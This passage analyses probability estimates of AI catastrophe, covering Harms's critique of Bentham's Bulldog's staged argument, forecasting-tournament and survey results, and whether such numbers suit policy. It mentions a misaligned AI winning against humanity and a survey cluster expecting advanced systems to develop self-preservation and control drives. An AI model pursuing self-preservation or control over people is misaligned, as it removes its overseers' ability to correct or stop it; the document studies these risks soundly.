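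In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three parts of the multiple-stage fallacy: conditioning too weakly, leaving out other routes to catastrophe, and choosing middling probabilities. In an answer that Harms quotes, Bentham's Bulldog agrees that enough stages and enough false modesty can make almost anything look improbable, but points out that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. He says his numbers already assume that the other stages have failed. He also thinks the comparison with Silver's forecast is flawed, because a candidate who had survived three stages was very likely to survive the rest, while a world with misaligned AI and no warnings could still avoid catastrophe.

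Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can be sound but denies that saying "conditional" is enough. His best evidence is a remark in the review that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many steps. Taking an outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, without going into its details. Harms imagines a forecaster who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. The forecaster has no idea about a year like 2093 and settles on a 99% chance of survival. A hundred such answers imply a 63% chance of ruin, though none of them reflects any knowledge about the year in question. The example produces a pessimistic estimate, so the criticism applies equally to people who list many requirements for survival.

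Harms's most important criticism is of the two alignment stages. If ordinary training and better methods each have a 70% chance of working, they amount to a single 91% chance that alignment succeeds, and Harms asks why they are separate. The later stage matters only if ordinary training has failed, but in that case several of the reasons for optimism about the later stage, such as steering the AI's motives through reinforcement learning, must have failed too. One reader showed that part of this criticism was wrong, because Harms had taken "RLHF" to mean one technique when Bentham's Bulldog meant the ordinary methods in general. Harms conceded the point, but this broader meaning leaves fewer methods for the later stage.

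Suppose the success of both sets of methods depends on whether alignment is easy, which has a probability of two-thirds. Each set works 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. Each still averages 70%, but both fail in 21.5% of worlds, compared with 9% if their failures were independent. Once ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, and the better methods have only a 28% chance of working. The total risk rises from 2.6% to 6.2%. To keep his 70%, Bentham's Bulldog has to believe that the later methods differ enough from the earlier ones to work where those failed. He offers some reasons, including tools for reading a model's internal states and help from AI systems with the research.

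Harms is less persuasive on the near miss. He breaks it into five steps: the AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must unite against it, they must win, and they must keep the technology banned almost permanently. At 80% each, the steps multiply to about one in three, and he calls 60% overconfident. But the 80% is a round number taken from an illustration in the review, and a world that had united and won would be much more likely than usual to keep its ban. Ignoring that dependence is the same error Harms objects to. His stronger argument is his prediction that, after a disaster, governments would close civilian projects and race each other with state-controlled ones.

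He also lists paths to catastrophe that the stages don't cover: misuse, gradual disempowerment, a single rogue AI among many aligned ones, and unknown risks. Bentham's Bulldog's separate 8% allows for some of these.

Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5%, assuming somebody builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. The inputs in the next table change step by step under the same assumption.

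| Alignment succeeds | A near miss leads to a shutdown | The AI can't win | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 60% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 91% | 33% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 27% |
| 10% | 33% | 20% | 48% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 81% |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 94% |

Using Harms's figure for the near miss, with no other change, brings the estimate almost to his 5% line. The estimate is much further from the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, mostly because of alignment. If alignment were sure to fail, the estimate would be eleven times as high. Ruling out a shutdown would multiply it by only 2.5, and making the AI sure to win by only 1.25. Debating whether alignment has a 91% or a 50% chance of success would therefore settle much more than debating Chernobyl and COVID.

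Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. Bentham's Bulldog's separate numbers then amount to 97% confidence that superintelligence would turn out fine if built. Someone who accepts all those numbers but would never have given 97% as an overall estimate is being inconsistent, and has to revise either the separate numbers or the overall estimate.

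### Totals that people gave directly

The largest set of direct estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) took part for four months. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median estimates for the period to 2100 as 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for human extinction, and the superforecasters' as 9% and 1%.

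The tournament also asked about separate causes of extinction. Both groups considered AI the most dangerous.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Sum of these three | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Total when asked directly | 6% | 1% |

The risks from the named causes add up to less than the total risk, and natural pandemics and other natural disasters contribute too little to make up the difference. If the rest came entirely from unnamed causes, the named ones would account for about three-quarters of the total risk in the experts' estimates and under half in the superforecasters'.

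The median forecasts for separate causes needn't add up to the median total, even when each forecaster is consistent. If three forecasters each see a 9% danger from a different cause and none from the other two, all three give a total of 9%, but the median for each cause is zero. The gap between the median total and the sum of the medians is therefore poor evidence of how much danger the forecasters thought was unlisted. The survey that Bates used is a better test because the same people estimated both the separate steps and the overall answer. The product of their steps was about a fifth below their direct answer, which is the direction expected from the multiple-stage fallacy.

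Comparisons with the tournament also need to account for which outcomes each estimate covers. Scott Alexander, who gives 33% for AI alone, notes in *The Extinction Tournament* that Ord's total of 16% is sixteen times the superforecasters' figure and more than twice the experts'. But Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse and oppression as well as extinction, so part of the difference comes from the definition. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% looks close to the experts' 3% for AI, but it includes disempowerment.

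These totals are hard to use as a yardstick for estimates built from parts because the two groups of forecasters disagreed. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report that months of debate, with incentives to persuade, brought little convergence, and that the disagreement was widest on AI. The forecasts are also old, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Bentham's Bulldog, who cites superforecasters in support of his own view, admits that they had hugely underestimated AI progress.

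AI researchers in later surveys gave higher figures than the superforecasters did. A reader who defended Bentham's Bulldog against Harms cited a large survey in which the median researcher put the risk at 5%, about twice Bentham's Bulldog's figure and far below Soares's. But a median doesn't show how widely the answers vary. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

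For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 replies. Their views formed two clusters. People in one tended to think of AI as a controllable tool, to believe that anyone can switch off a system that misbehaves, and to consider catastrophic risks overstated. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Someone's answer about one stage of an AI catastrophe therefore helps to predict their answers about the other stages, which is another reason to keep each expert's answers together.

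The survey also suggests that people with a low estimate of the risk may still be concerned about it. 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. These percentages may not represent the field, because the response rate was 10% and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Respondents also rated their agreement with statements, not the probability of a catastrophe, so the survey provides no total to compare with one calculated by multiplication.

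### Whether the numbers are fit for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't be guided by these estimates at all, because putting numbers on speculation makes it seem more authoritative than it is. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments have to set priorities, and that nobody expects them to prepare for an alien invasion merely because it is possible.

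The tournament's figures show how hard it would be to find out whose judgement is better. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, although the experts' figure was eight times as high. Success at predicting elections or oil prices doesn't help much either, because those forecasts hardly test whether someone can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one.

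The usual reply is that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. Suppose a regulation would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, but its costs are as bad as a 0.2 percentage point increase in that risk. The regulation is worth having if the risk is above 2%. Ministers therefore act as if the risk is below 2% if they reject the regulation as too expensive, and above 2% if they adopt it. If they write their estimate down, other people can at least dispute it.

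That reply is correct as far as it goes, but it doesn't make the estimate any less of a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that "2.6%" looks more like a measurement than "probably not, but I'm worried" does. They prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. This preference is sensible for measures with small drawbacks, but if the risk is high, it wrongly rules out measures with large drawbacks that only a serious danger could justify. They also claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. That is itself a judgement about probabilities, and the same lack of evidence counts against it.

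For a policymaker, the range matters more than the central figure. The regulation in the example has a threshold of 2%, so the experts' 3% and Soares's 90% would justify it, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. If the regulation cost a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to 0.2% and all three estimates would justify it, so the government wouldn't need to know which was right.
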